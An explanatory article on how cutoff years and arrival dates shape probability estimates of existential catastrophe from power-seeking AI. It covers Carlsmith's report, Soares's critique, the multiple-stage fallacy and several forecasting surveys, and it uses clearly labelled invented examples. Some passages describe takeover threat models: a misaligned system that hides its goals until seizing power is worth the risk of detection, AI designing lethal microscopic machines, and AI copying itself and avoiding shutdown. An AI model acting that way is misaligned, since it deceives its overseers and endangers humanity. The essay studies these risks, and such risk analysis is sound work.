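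### An average over arrival dates

Because the condition names no date, each later credence has to be an average over all the dates it allows, and so does their product. The risk given arrival, c, is the average of the risks for the possible arrival dates, where each date counts in proportion to its probability if arrival happens by 2070. If we divide the years up to 2070 into n periods, then:

c = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ

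Here w₁ is the probability that APS systems first become feasible in period 1, given that they become feasible by 2070. The term r₁ is the probability that all the later premises come true by 2070 if the systems first become feasible in period 1. The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 100%.

Two people can agree on the 65% probability that powerful AI arrives by 2070, and on the risk for each possible arrival date, but still disagree about c, the risk given arrival by 2070, because one expects arrival in the 2030s and the other in the 2060s. Carlsmith gives a single probability of arrival for the whole period and does not divide it among dates. His 7.9% for c depends on when he expects the systems to arrive, but readers cannot tell from his report when that is.

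### Time left before the cutoff

The later powerful AI arrives, the less time is left for a catastrophe before 2070. How much this matters depends on how quickly people would deploy the systems and how quickly a catastrophe would follow.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, criticises the 2021 report and Carlsmith replies point by point. In his replies, Carlsmith says he expects a significant delay between the development of an AI system and its large-scale use, at least for many applications. He compares this delay to the slow adoption of electricity and self-driving cars, and expects regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology to cause it more than any special caution about alignment.

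More time could pass after deployment. Carlsmith points out in the report that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years because seizing power openly is not yet worth the risk of detection. Some ways of gaining power are also slow. Developing new technology can require laboratories and physical experiments, and a factory for advanced computer chips costs billions of dollars.

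Soares expects events to move much faster than Carlsmith does. He thinks a system that can reason deeply enough could find a way to kill everyone, for instance by designing microscopic machines that spread unnoticed. In his view, AI's contribution to AI research might determine whether the final phase lasts three months or three years. If he is right, the 2070 cutoff mainly excludes catastrophes that follow arrival in the last few years before it. With the delays Carlsmith expects, arrival in the 2060s would add little to the total.

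### Time for alignment work

Premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, depends on how much researchers have learned by the time the systems arrive. Carlsmith worries that if developers use anything like current machine learning, they will select systems for measurable performance without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But he adds that "50 years is a long time to make progress in this respect".

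Fifty years is roughly the time between his report and the 2070 cutoff. Researchers would have that long only if the systems arrived close to 2070, and arrival in 2030 would give them nine years. Anyone who lowers their credence in premise 3 because researchers have fifty years to work on the problem should lower it less for earlier arrival dates.

Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. He attributes most of our chance of surviving until 2070 to the possibility that we have more time than he expects.

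But some years of research may contribute more than others. Carlsmith expects researchers to spend years working with systems similar enough to APS systems that they can learn about the real problem, with increasing help from other AI tools. If most of the progress comes in those years, the length of that phase matters more than the arrival date. Researchers could then be less prepared for APS systems that arrive in 2060 after a sudden breakthrough than for ones that arrive in 2035 after a decade of gradual improvement. Soares doubts that such a phase would be long enough, because he expects alignment to be too hard to solve between the time one team has a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deploys one.

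In the same exchange, Carlsmith remarks that "absolute alignment easiness" seems pretty uncorrelated with timelines. Premise 3 could still depend on the arrival date, because a later date would give researchers more time to work on alignment, even if the problem itself is no easier.

### How closely the systems resemble today's

Carlsmith notes that the arrival date also affects how much we can learn from existing AI. If APS systems arrive soon, developers will probably build them with methods like today's. Carlsmith told Soares that when he imagined arrival within five years, he mainly imagined that scaling up systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had worked. In that case, his concern about selecting systems whose objectives nobody understands would apply directly. Developers in 2065 might use a very different method, which could have different problems or fewer of them.

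Evidence from present systems can also be reassuring. Carlsmith thought that the lack of planning or strategic awareness in the AI systems of 2021 might partly reflect what developers could build, but might also be a clue that the most economically important future systems would lack these properties too. That would be a reason to lower the credence for premise 2, which concerns incentives, and a stronger reason for systems built in 2025 than for systems built in 2065.

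Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could take control of factories, laboratories and weapons more easily if they were automated than if they needed human workers, and that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time APS systems exist. A later arrival could therefore make disempowerment easier, even though it leaves more time for alignment research. Defences against hacking will also change, and it is hard to know whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

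### An invented example

The table illustrates the effect of the date with invented numbers, chosen to give almost the same total as Carlsmith's. The "eventual risk" is the probability that a catastrophe ever follows if the systems arrive in a given period.

| Period of arrival | Probability of arrival | Eventual risk | Share of catastrophes by 2070 | Risk by 2070 given arrival in this period | Contribution to the total |
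|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2040 | 30% | 12% | 100% | 12% | 3.60 points |
| 2041–2055 | 20% | 8% | 80% | 6.4% | 1.28 points |
| 2056–2070 | 15% | 6% | 30% | 1.8% | 0.27 points |
| Any time by 2070 | 65% | | | 7.9% | 5.15 points |

The 7.9% in the bottom row is c, the average of 12%, 6.4% and 1.8%, weighted by the chance of arrival in each period.

If APS systems become feasible in 2035, a forecaster who accepts these numbers should raise her estimate of a catastrophe by 2070 from 5.15% to 12%, not to 7.9%. The 7.9% figure would be correct only if she learned that the systems arrive by 2070 but not when, which could hardly happen because anyone who sees them arrive also knows the date.

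If the systems first become feasible in 2060, her estimate should be 1.8%, lower than the 5.15% she started with, even though the arrival premise has turned out to be true. By then the most dangerous dates have passed, and any catastrophe that follows will probably come after 2070.

Years without arrival change both the probability of arrival (p) and the risk given arrival (c). If the systems have not arrived by the end of 2040, the probability that they arrive by 2070 falls from 65% to 50%, because 35 of the remaining 70 percentage points of probability are on arrival between 2041 and 2070. c falls from 7.9% to 4.4%, so the total risk becomes 2.2%. A forecaster who updated p but left c at 7.9% would get 4.0%, nearly twice as much.

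The dates also matter when the probability of arrival stays at 65%. If a reader assigns only 10% to arrival in the first period, 20% to the second and 35% to the third, and keeps the risks in the table, her total risk is 3.1% and her c is 4.8%.

### When early arrival is less dangerous

The table shows the highest eventual risk for early arrival, as we would expect if time for alignment research mattered most. Someone who thinks the familiarity of early systems or the lack of automated infrastructure matters more could reverse the order of the three risks, to 6%, 8% and 12%. If the systems then arrived in 2035, her estimate would be 6%, lower than Carlsmith's 7.9%.

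With the same probabilities of arrival and the same shares of catastrophes occurring by 2070, the reversed risks give a total of only 3.6% and a c of 5.6%. News of early arrival would still raise her estimate slightly, from 5.6% to 6%, because the 2070 cutoff leaves out 70% of the catastrophes that follow late arrival.

The result is different if she agrees with Soares that events would move quickly. Suppose practically every catastrophe follows arrival quickly enough to happen before 2070. The reversed risks then give a total of 5.2% and a c of 8.0%, very close to Carlsmith's figures, and learning that arrival came early would lower her estimate from 8.0% to 6%. So people can hold opposite views about whether early arrival is bad news and still give the same 5% total and the same 8% risk given arrival.

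### How the date connects the later premises

If the same arrival dates make several of the later premises more likely, a reader can't get the right estimate by averaging each premise's probability over the dates and then multiplying the averages. A made-up example with two steps and two dates shows why.

Suppose that APS systems are equally likely to arrive early or late, given that they arrive by 2070. Suppose also that after early arrival, there is a 60% chance that misaligned systems cause great damage and, if they do, a 60% chance that the damage grows into disempowerment. After late arrival, both chances are 20%. The probability of disempowerment is then 36% if arrival is early and 4% if it is late, an average of 20%.

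Early and late arrival are equally likely at the start, but great damage is three times as likely after early arrival. If great damage has happened, the chance that arrival was early is therefore 75%. This makes the probability of disempowerment given great damage 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. Multiplying that by the 40% probability of great damage gives 20%. Averaging each step separately gives only 16% (40% × 40%), because it gives early and late arrival equal weight even after great damage has happened.

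The mistake can also make the result too high. Early arrival might make great damage more likely but disempowerment less likely. If their respective chances were 60% and 20% after early arrival, and 20% and 60% after late arrival, the correct result would be 12%, but multiplying the separate averages would still give 16%.

The table of three periods shows the same shift in weights. The first period accounts for 46% of arrivals by 2070 but 70% of catastrophes. A reader who is estimating premise 5 on the assumption that premises 1 to 4 are true should imagine a world in which the systems probably came early.

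### The multiple-stage objection

Few people would make such adjustments accurately in their heads. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, considers this a reason to avoid arguments with many steps. In what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone lists many stages that must happen before an outcome, gives each a moderate probability without adjusting for the earlier stages having happened, and multiplies these to get a low probability.

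The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the standard example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which implies a chance of at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. If he still had a 50% chance at each of the last two, his chance of the nomination would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

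The low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The entry says the error was probably in the last two 50% figures. A candidate who has survived four difficult stages is probably stronger than Silver had thought, so his chances in the fifth and sixth should be higher. Silver knew about conditional probability, but people update less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen.

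In Carlsmith's argument, this difficulty grows along the chain. He already expected APS systems to arrive, so supposing that premise 1 is true barely changes his picture of the world. By premise 5, he has to suppose that four premises are all true, when he had put their joint probability at 13.5%. He would have to picture a world that had failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI, and judge how capable its AI systems and how incompetent its institutions would probably be. In reply to Soares, he said that he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect a stronger correlation between damage on that scale and full disempowerment, but he gave no new figure.

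If a reader gives the first premise, that powerful AI arrives by 2070, a probability of only 10%, its arrival by that date would show that her understanding of AI progress was badly wrong. She might also have been wrong about how quickly the systems would improve afterwards, or about which experts to trust. So she can't be sure she would still give the later premises the same probabilities after such a surprise.

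Soares also objects that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, they will give answers near 50%, and the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the form of the argument. He found a milder version of the effect in his own answers. His credences for Carlsmith's three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, but when he quickly estimated all six premises he got 69%. He thought both results were too low.

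Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, corrects for the problem informally. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he shows the distribution he gets by multiplying his six credences and says his real view is somewhat more pessimistic for reasons related to the fallacy.

Soares also objects to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs many steps, and gives an example in which survival needs them instead. To survive to 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares does not endorse the numbers, but the example shows that a list of plausible conditions can make either outcome look unlikely. Eli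 Lifland raises a similar concern in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks that Carlsmith's framing concentrates on avoiding a catastrophe, when people should be asking how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, and that this may bias risk estimates downwards.

Carlsmith replies that the survival argument depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions to survive. Humanity surely has some chance of surviving even if powerful AI arrives within 20 years. As an illustration, if humanity had a 30% chance of surviving whenever at least one condition was missing, its overall chance would be 46%, about twice the product.

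### Replies to the objection

Carlsmith discusses the fallacy in his report and accepts that people may find it hard to update on earlier premises, and that a longer list of premises may lower the final estimate. But he argues that a short list can also bias the estimate, because a forecaster who combines several requirements into one premise, or estimates the conclusion directly, may overlook how many conditions must hold for the conclusion to be true. Neither bias is enough to show that the other method is better.

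Carlsmith's replies to Soares also discuss how many premises an argument should have. Some claims consist of several unlikely parts, and a forecaster should split them up. An example is the claim that a particular person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating her. In other cases, one underlying fact makes all the stages more likely, and a good argument should include that fact as a premise. For Trump's nomination, the fact might be that he was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith thinks AI risk has at least two separate parts, the arrival of AI and people dying as a result, and he regards three premises as close to the minimum.

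This advice suggests making the arrival date explicit, because the date could raise or lower the probability of several later premises together. Carlsmith lists timelines among the factors that might connect the premises, along with institutional competence and the speed of AI progress, and he hoped to develop versions of the argument built around such factors.

Arrival could also be evidence about whose forecasts to trust. Carlsmith suggests that alignment difficulty and timelines may be connected mainly through the possibility that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff". If someone had predicted both early arrival and disaster, and the systems then arrived early, others would have some reason to take the prediction of disaster more seriously, even though early arrival would not make alignment intrinsically harder. The strength of that reason would depend on how many less pessimistic people had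 also expected early arrival.

Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) defends estimates with many stages more generally. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could be revived. Kaufman answers that he did make each probability conditional on the earlier stages. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that stage would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He admits that it is very hard to take imagined information into account as fully as real information, and considers this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

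He also points out that businesses often estimate what share of people will complete a process by estimating each step, and says this works much better than guessing the final share. The comparison supports the method, but only partly supports its use for AI risk. A business can count how many of the customers who reach the third step go on to the fourth. Nobody has observed a world with APS systems, so a forecaster has to imagine every step after they arrive.

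Listing alternative routes to catastrophe can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 2%. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 18%. If a forecaster puts each at 5%, which still seems small, she gets 40%.

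### The three-premise version

Carlsmith checked his six-premise estimate with a three-premise version, in which he assigned 65% to arrival, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to everything from deployment to existential catastrophe. The 35% is slightly lower than the 40% in the six-premise version because it isn't conditional on strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith expects that without such incentives, misaligned systems would less often look attractive enough to deploy. The three premises multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six.

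This is some evidence against the simplest version of Soares's complaint. If Carlsmith had given every premise a similar probability regardless of how much it covered, halving the number of premises would have raised the total sharply. His six credences have a geometric mean of 61%, and three premises at 61% would give 23%. In the short version, the geometric mean of his three credences is 36%, so he did give lower probabilities to premises that covered more.

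But he also says he tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, so the totals are similar partly because he aimed for that. A person who underestimated the risk with six premises, and then chose three numbers to fit the same beliefs, would underestimate it again. The check also cannot reveal a mistake about arrival, because he used 65% both times.

The two totals are slightly inconsistent. Every catastrophe that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, and the short version covers some catastrophes that happen without strong incentives. Its total should therefore be at least 5.1%, but it is about half a percentage point lower. Raising Carlsmith's final 20% to at least 22.6% would remove the inconsistency. The difference is small compared with his uncertainty, but it is in the opposite direction from the one expected under the multiple-stage objection.

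Carlsmith also restated both versions positively, as the chance that humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe, and got about 95%. This does not reassure Soares, because in these versions humanity is safe if any one of several things goes well, so moderate probabilities raise the chance of survival just as they lower the chance of catastrophe in the original. Carlsmith agrees that he meant the positive versions mainly to address a different problem, which is that people may feel it is more respectable to give low probabilities to any claim they are asked about.

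A better test would give the three-premise version to one group of forecasters and the six-premise version to another, with nobody seeing both. The survey of Good Judgment's 21 superforecasters included an extra question about the multiple-stage fallacy, according to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, but they all gave credences for the six-premise version.

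## What happens when the cutoff year is moved or removed

Carlsmith used 2070 in every version of his argument, long or short, so none of his checks tested the date itself. He says a later date would raise his figures, but not by how much. The increase depends on how much more likely powerful AI is to arrive by the new date, and on how much more likely AI that arrives by 2070 is to cause a catastrophe when there is more time for one to happen.

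Suppose a forecaster moves the cutoff from 2070 to 2100. APS systems that first become feasible in 2085 now satisfy the arrival premise, so the probability of arrival goes up. Systems that become feasible in 2065 already satisfied it, but they now have 35 years to cause a catastrophe instead of five. Both changes can only raise the total probability of catastrophe, because any catastrophe complete by 2070 is also complete by 2100. If the forecaster's total is lower with the later cutoff, her forecasts are inconsistent.

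Moving the cutoff later can raise or lower c, the risk given arrival. This risk rises only if the total risk grows by a larger proportion than p, the probability of arrival by the cutoff. Giving early systems more time to cause a catastrophe raises c. Counting late arrivals lowers it if they are less dangerous than earlier ones, or if they come so close to the new cutoff that few catastrophes can follow in time.

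### The invented example with other cutoffs

The invented example with three arrival periods ended in 2070, with 35% of the probability left over. Suppose 15 percentage points of this go to arrival between 2071 and 2100, with an eventual risk of 6%, and the other 20 go to futures in which APS systems never become feasible.

With a cutoff of 2055, only the first two periods count, so p is 50%. Suppose 85% of the catastrophes that follow arrival in the first period happen by 2055, as do 30% of those that follow arrival in the second. The two periods then contribute 3.06 and 0.48 percentage points to the total.

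Suppose the cutoff is 2100, and that by then every catastrophe that follows arrival by 2070 has happened, along with 60% of those that follow later arrival. Arrival by 2070 then contributes 6.10 points to the risk estimate, and later arrival contributes 0.54. With no cutoff, later arrival contributes its full 0.90 points.

| Cutoff | Arrival probability (p) | Total | Risk given arrival (c) | Total if only p changes |
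|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2055 | 50% | 3.54% | 7.1% | 3.96% |
| 2070 | 65% | 5.15% | 7.9% | 5.15% |
| 2100 | 80% | 6.64% | 8.3% | 6.34% |
| None | 80% | 7.00% | 8.8% | 6.34% |

The last column shows the total a reader gets by changing p and leaving c at its 2070 value. This total is too high for the earlier cutoff, because systems arriving in the 2040s would have little time to do harm by 2055, and too low for the later cutoffs.

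Her error for 2100 is small only because two mistakes partly cancel. The total actually grows by 1.49 points between 2070 and 2100, of which 0.54 come from systems that arrive after 2070 and 0.95 from earlier systems that have had longer to go wrong. By rescaling p, she adds 1.19 points for the later arrivals, more than twice their real contribution, and nothing for the extra time the earlier systems have had.

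In this example c rises with each later cutoff, but it would fall if catastrophes always followed arrival almost at once. All 6.10 points of risk from arrivals by 2070 would then count at the 2070 cutoff, making c 9.4%. Moving the cutoff to 2100 would add 15 points of arrival probability at a risk of only 6%. The total would rise to 7.0%, but c would drop to 8.8%.

Rescaling p gives exactly the right answer if catastrophes either follow AI's arrival immediately or have no deadline, and if the eventual risk is the same for every arrival date. A reader who doubts either condition has to estimate c again for each new cutoff.

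A low total is also reassuring only about the years up to the cutoff. Carlsmith's positive versions put the chance that humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe through 2070 at about 95%. In the example, 94.85% of futures reach the end of 2070 without a catastrophe, but about one in fifty of those has one later. Carlsmith allows for this when he writes that he would be much less worried if one of his premises turned out to be false, "at least for the next half-century".

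### Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its participants about the same outcomes at three dates. An AI catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction meant that AI reduces the human population below 5,000. Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians for the superforecasters and for the 30 or so experts on AI:

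| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The figures in all four rows necessarily rise with the date, but at different rates. Subtracting medians, which gives only a rough guide to when people expect the harm, suggests that the superforecasters placed about 92% of their extinction risk by 2100 in the years after 2050, while the experts placed about 63% there. If the tournament had stopped at 2050, the superforecasters' extinction figure would have been about one-thirteenth of their figure for 2100, and the experts' would have been more than a third of theirs.

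The experts were more worried than the superforecasters at every cutoff date, but how large the gap looks depends on the year and the measure chosen. The experts' probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about eight times for 2100. In percentage points, the gap instead grew, from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

Moving the cutoff year can even change which risk ranks higher. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030 (0.001% against 0.0001%). But they thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050, and about five times as likely by 2100. For catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, nuclear weapons remained the more likely cause, but they went from 50 times as likely as AI by 2030 to less than twice as likely by 2100. This may be because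 nuclear weapons already exist, while AI capable of such harm might not yet.

These dates also matter when comparing the tournament with Carlsmith's report. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 5% for 2070 in the same row as the superforecasters' 0.38% for 2100, and warns that the other forecasts may use different definitions or dates. A straight line between the superforecasters' medians for 2050 and 2100 gives about 0.17% for 2070. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is about 29 times that figure, compared with 13 times the figure for 2100. Part of the gap remains because the forecasts cover different outcomes, since all humans could lose power permanently without the population falling below 5,000.

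Later cutoffs also make it harder to reward accuracy. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for dates after 2030 the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Superforecasters and experts who did this well tended to give lower risk estimates. Hadshar considers it plausible that they will also be better at predicting the outcomes, but there is too little evidence to be sure.

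In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel about AI catastrophes. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the question concerned a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the superforecasters' median probabilities as 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. The experts' medians for the same dates were 0.3%, 2% and 5%.

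The superforecasters' 2026 figure for 2100 is close to the one from 2022, but their figure for 2030 is ten times higher, even though the period it covers had shrunk by nearly half. A forecast for 2100 alone would not have shown this shift towards the near future. The panels consisted of different people, so some of the change may reflect who took part. The same is true of the experts, whose medians for all three dates were lower in 2026 than in 2022.

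### A limit of one hundred years

AI Impacts tested the effect of a cutoff more directly. In its 2023 survey, it asked some AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It asked others the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. It assigned the two versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

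The time limit made little difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% both with and without it. The mean was 16.2% among the 1,321 people who saw no limit and 14.4% among the 655 who saw one. A higher mean without a limit is expected, but the answers varied so widely that a gap of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* infers from the dated question that if the chance is 5% within a hundred years, it is presumably at least 5% for all time. The reverse does not follow, because a probability with no time limit doesn't show how much of the risk falls before any given year.

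A cutoff's effect depends on how much of the probability of arrival it excludes, so the similar answers do not show that cutoffs are unimportant. Forecasts in the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. For a respondent with that forecast, a cutoff of 2123 excludes little of the probability, while a cutoff of 2070 would exclude much more. In the invented example, removing a cutoff of 2100 raises the total by only a twentieth, while removing one of 2070 raises it by more than a third.

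Some respondents may also have paid little attention to the time limit. One reason to suspect this is a third version of the question, also without a limit, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control future advanced AI systems. That is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the general one. Yet the median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. The change in wording moved the mean further than the hundred-year limit did, and it raised the mean, which could not have happened if people had answered both questions consistently.

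In the next survey, from December 2024, the median answer to the general question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio. The mean across all three versions was almost the same, 18.2%. The time limit may still have mattered, because a lower mean for the version with a limit could have offset a higher one for the version about control.

### Sceptics and concerned experts over a thousand years

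Two groups that disagreed about AI risk were closer in their views over a much longer time horizon in a study from April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about it. The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and debating to find out why they disagreed.

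The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which annual world GDP stays below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The collapse only had to begin by 2100, since nobody could check by then whether it would last that long. At the end of the project, the median forecast was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% in the concerned group.

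Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive by 2100 explains none of this gap. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then, and the concerned group gave 88%. If we divide each group's total risk estimate by its probability of arrival, the risk given arrival is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The two estimates would therefore still differ by a factor of more than 150 if the groups had agreed on the probability of arrival.

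The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about how quickly the world would change once powerful AI existed. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. For someone who expects change to take centuries, a cutoff of 2100 excludes most of the period in which AI could do the greatest harm.

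When Rosenberg and colleagues extended the question from 2100 to the next thousand years, they also broadened the outcome. The sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. The longer question included extinction through AI, a 50% fall in population through misaligned AI, and a fall in human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. It would therefore cover a world in which billions of people live miserably, even though such a world would not meet the definition used for 2100.

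The two medians therefore cannot show how much of the convergence comes from the extra time. A rough calculation suggests that the broader outcome and the longer horizon could both matter. If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. The broader outcome would then have multiplied their estimate by about 19, from 0.12% to 2.3%, and the longer horizon by another 13. The real split could be quite different, because the study found only that the sceptics spread the probability more evenly than the concerned group, which expected most of the danger before 2100. The groups may still disagree sharply about extinction over a thousand years and agree mainly about less extreme harms.

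The result shows that a forecaster can be very sceptical of AI risk this century and still fairly pessimistic about AI in the long run. It also helps explain why the participants found few near-term events that would settle their disagreement. One of the best questions they found was whether an evaluation group would conclude, before 2030, that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts for 2100.

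### Separate deadlines for arrival and harm

Some questions, such as Good Judgment's about AGI, set one deadline for AGI's arrival and a later one for catastrophe. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2069 then does not have to lower her estimate of catastrophe just because AGI would arrive shortly before the first deadline.

The tournament's follow-up survey used this format. It isolates the effect of the harm deadline better than the thousand-year question does, because the condition and the outcome stay the same. Participants estimated the probability of extinction on the assumption that AGI had arisen by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The median for the 23 AI experts who answered was 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200.

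The superforecasters thus expected about two thirds of the extinction risk from such an arrival to fall after 2100, compared with about a seventh for the experts. When the condition was transformative AI by 2070 instead, the experts' answer rose from 3% to 5%, so their one-point increase may be partly due to the wording. Even so, the pattern fits the other evidence that superforecasters expect a long interval between powerful AI and disaster, and it suggests that an early deadline for harm lowers their estimates more than the experts'.

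Turning such a forecast back into a total requires adding a second branch for futures in which powerful AI does not arrive by the first deadline. This branch can be large when the deadline for harm is later, because it includes systems that arrive between the two dates. In the same survey, the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% probability. Multiplying that by the 1% conditional forecast gives 0.13%, but their median unconditional forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. If the medians can be treated as one person's beliefs, more than two fifths of the risk comes from futures in which AGI has not arrived by 2070.

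The Future Fund, a grant-making programme of the FTX Foundation, structured its 2022 estimates differently. It gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. It also estimated that if AGI arrives by 2070, there is a 15% chance that humanity will lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or drastically curtail its own future potential. The 15% includes such harm whenever it occurs, even after 2070.

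These three figures do not include a probability of AGI by 2070, so they cannot be multiplied directly. Linear interpolation between the 2043 and 2100 figures gives about 39% for 2070, and 15% of that is 5.8%. Hadshar's comparison lists this number for the Future Fund, with the date 2070, next to Carlsmith's 5%. The two estimates share a date but cover different events, because Carlsmith's whole sequence has to finish by 2070, while the Future Fund's estimate only requires AGI to arrive by then.

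In the invented example, the probability that APS systems arrive by 2070 and a catastrophe ever follows is 6.1%. It falls to 5.15% if the catastrophe must also happen by 2070. Given arrival by 2070, the corresponding risks are 9.4% and 7.9%. With no deadline for either event, the risk given arrival is 8.8%. Someone who multiplies a Future Fund style c by an arrival probability therefore gets the eventual risk from systems that arrive by the cutoff year, and should label it that way.

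Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members include several superforecasters, answered the FTX Foundation's questions in 2022. Eleven members gave AGI a 32% chance within twenty years and a 73% chance by 2100. They put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI was developed by 2070. These figures are averages of the members' odds after removing the most extreme answer at each end. Individual answers to the catastrophe question ranged from 4% to 98%. Many people in the effective altruism movement work on AI risk, and the average was 23% among the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining Samotsvety.

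Linear interpolation between Samotsvety's AGI forecasts gives about a 52% chance of AGI by 2070, which would make the eventual risk from AGI that arrives by then about 20%. Samotsvety also gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. That outcome is narrower than the one behind the 38%, which includes any existential catastrophe caused by AI, but the estimate allows AI to arrive as late as 2100. It also assumes that no other catastrophe strikes before APS systems exist, which raises it slightly by excluding futures in which, for example, a nuclear war prevents AI from ever arriving. The 25% and the 20% therefore do not conflict, and neither should replace Carlsmith's total for 2070.

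A forecaster can drop both dates and assume that powerful AI will arrive. AI Impacts did this in its 2023 survey when it asked researchers to suppose that machines able to do every task will exist at some point, and to judge the long-run effect on humanity. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

Assuming that such machines arrive removes any doubt about arrival, so it should raise the estimated risk unless much of the danger comes from weaker AI. Yet the mean under that assumption was well below the mean of 16.2% for extinction or similar disempowerment without it. The question's format may explain the lower mean. Respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and people may give a frightening possibility less weight when they see the alternatives beside it. *Thousands of AI Authors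 on the Future of AI* treats the answers as broadly consistent because the medians were similar, but the gap between the means is a reason not to divide one survey answer by another to obtain c.

### Vague dates and missing dates

Outside formal surveys, a cutoff can change when someone else reports the estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic, estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but the summary at the top refers to "this decade". The next ten years run to 2036, while this decade ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts, so the summary applies the same probability to a period less than half as long. The error may come from confusing Hubinger's estimate with a warning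 about the end of the decade from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects Hubinger's estimate and two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

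These people's percentages can't be ranked directly because they differ in their dates and conditions. Hubinger's figure implies a risk of more than 10% for any date after 2036 too, but he might give a much higher number for 2100. Irving's 50% is only an upper limit for earlier dates, so his estimate for 2036 could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 50%. Williams's 70% is conditional, so his overall risk also depends on how likely he thinks the condition is. If he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, his 70% would contribute 35 points to his overall risk for the three years.

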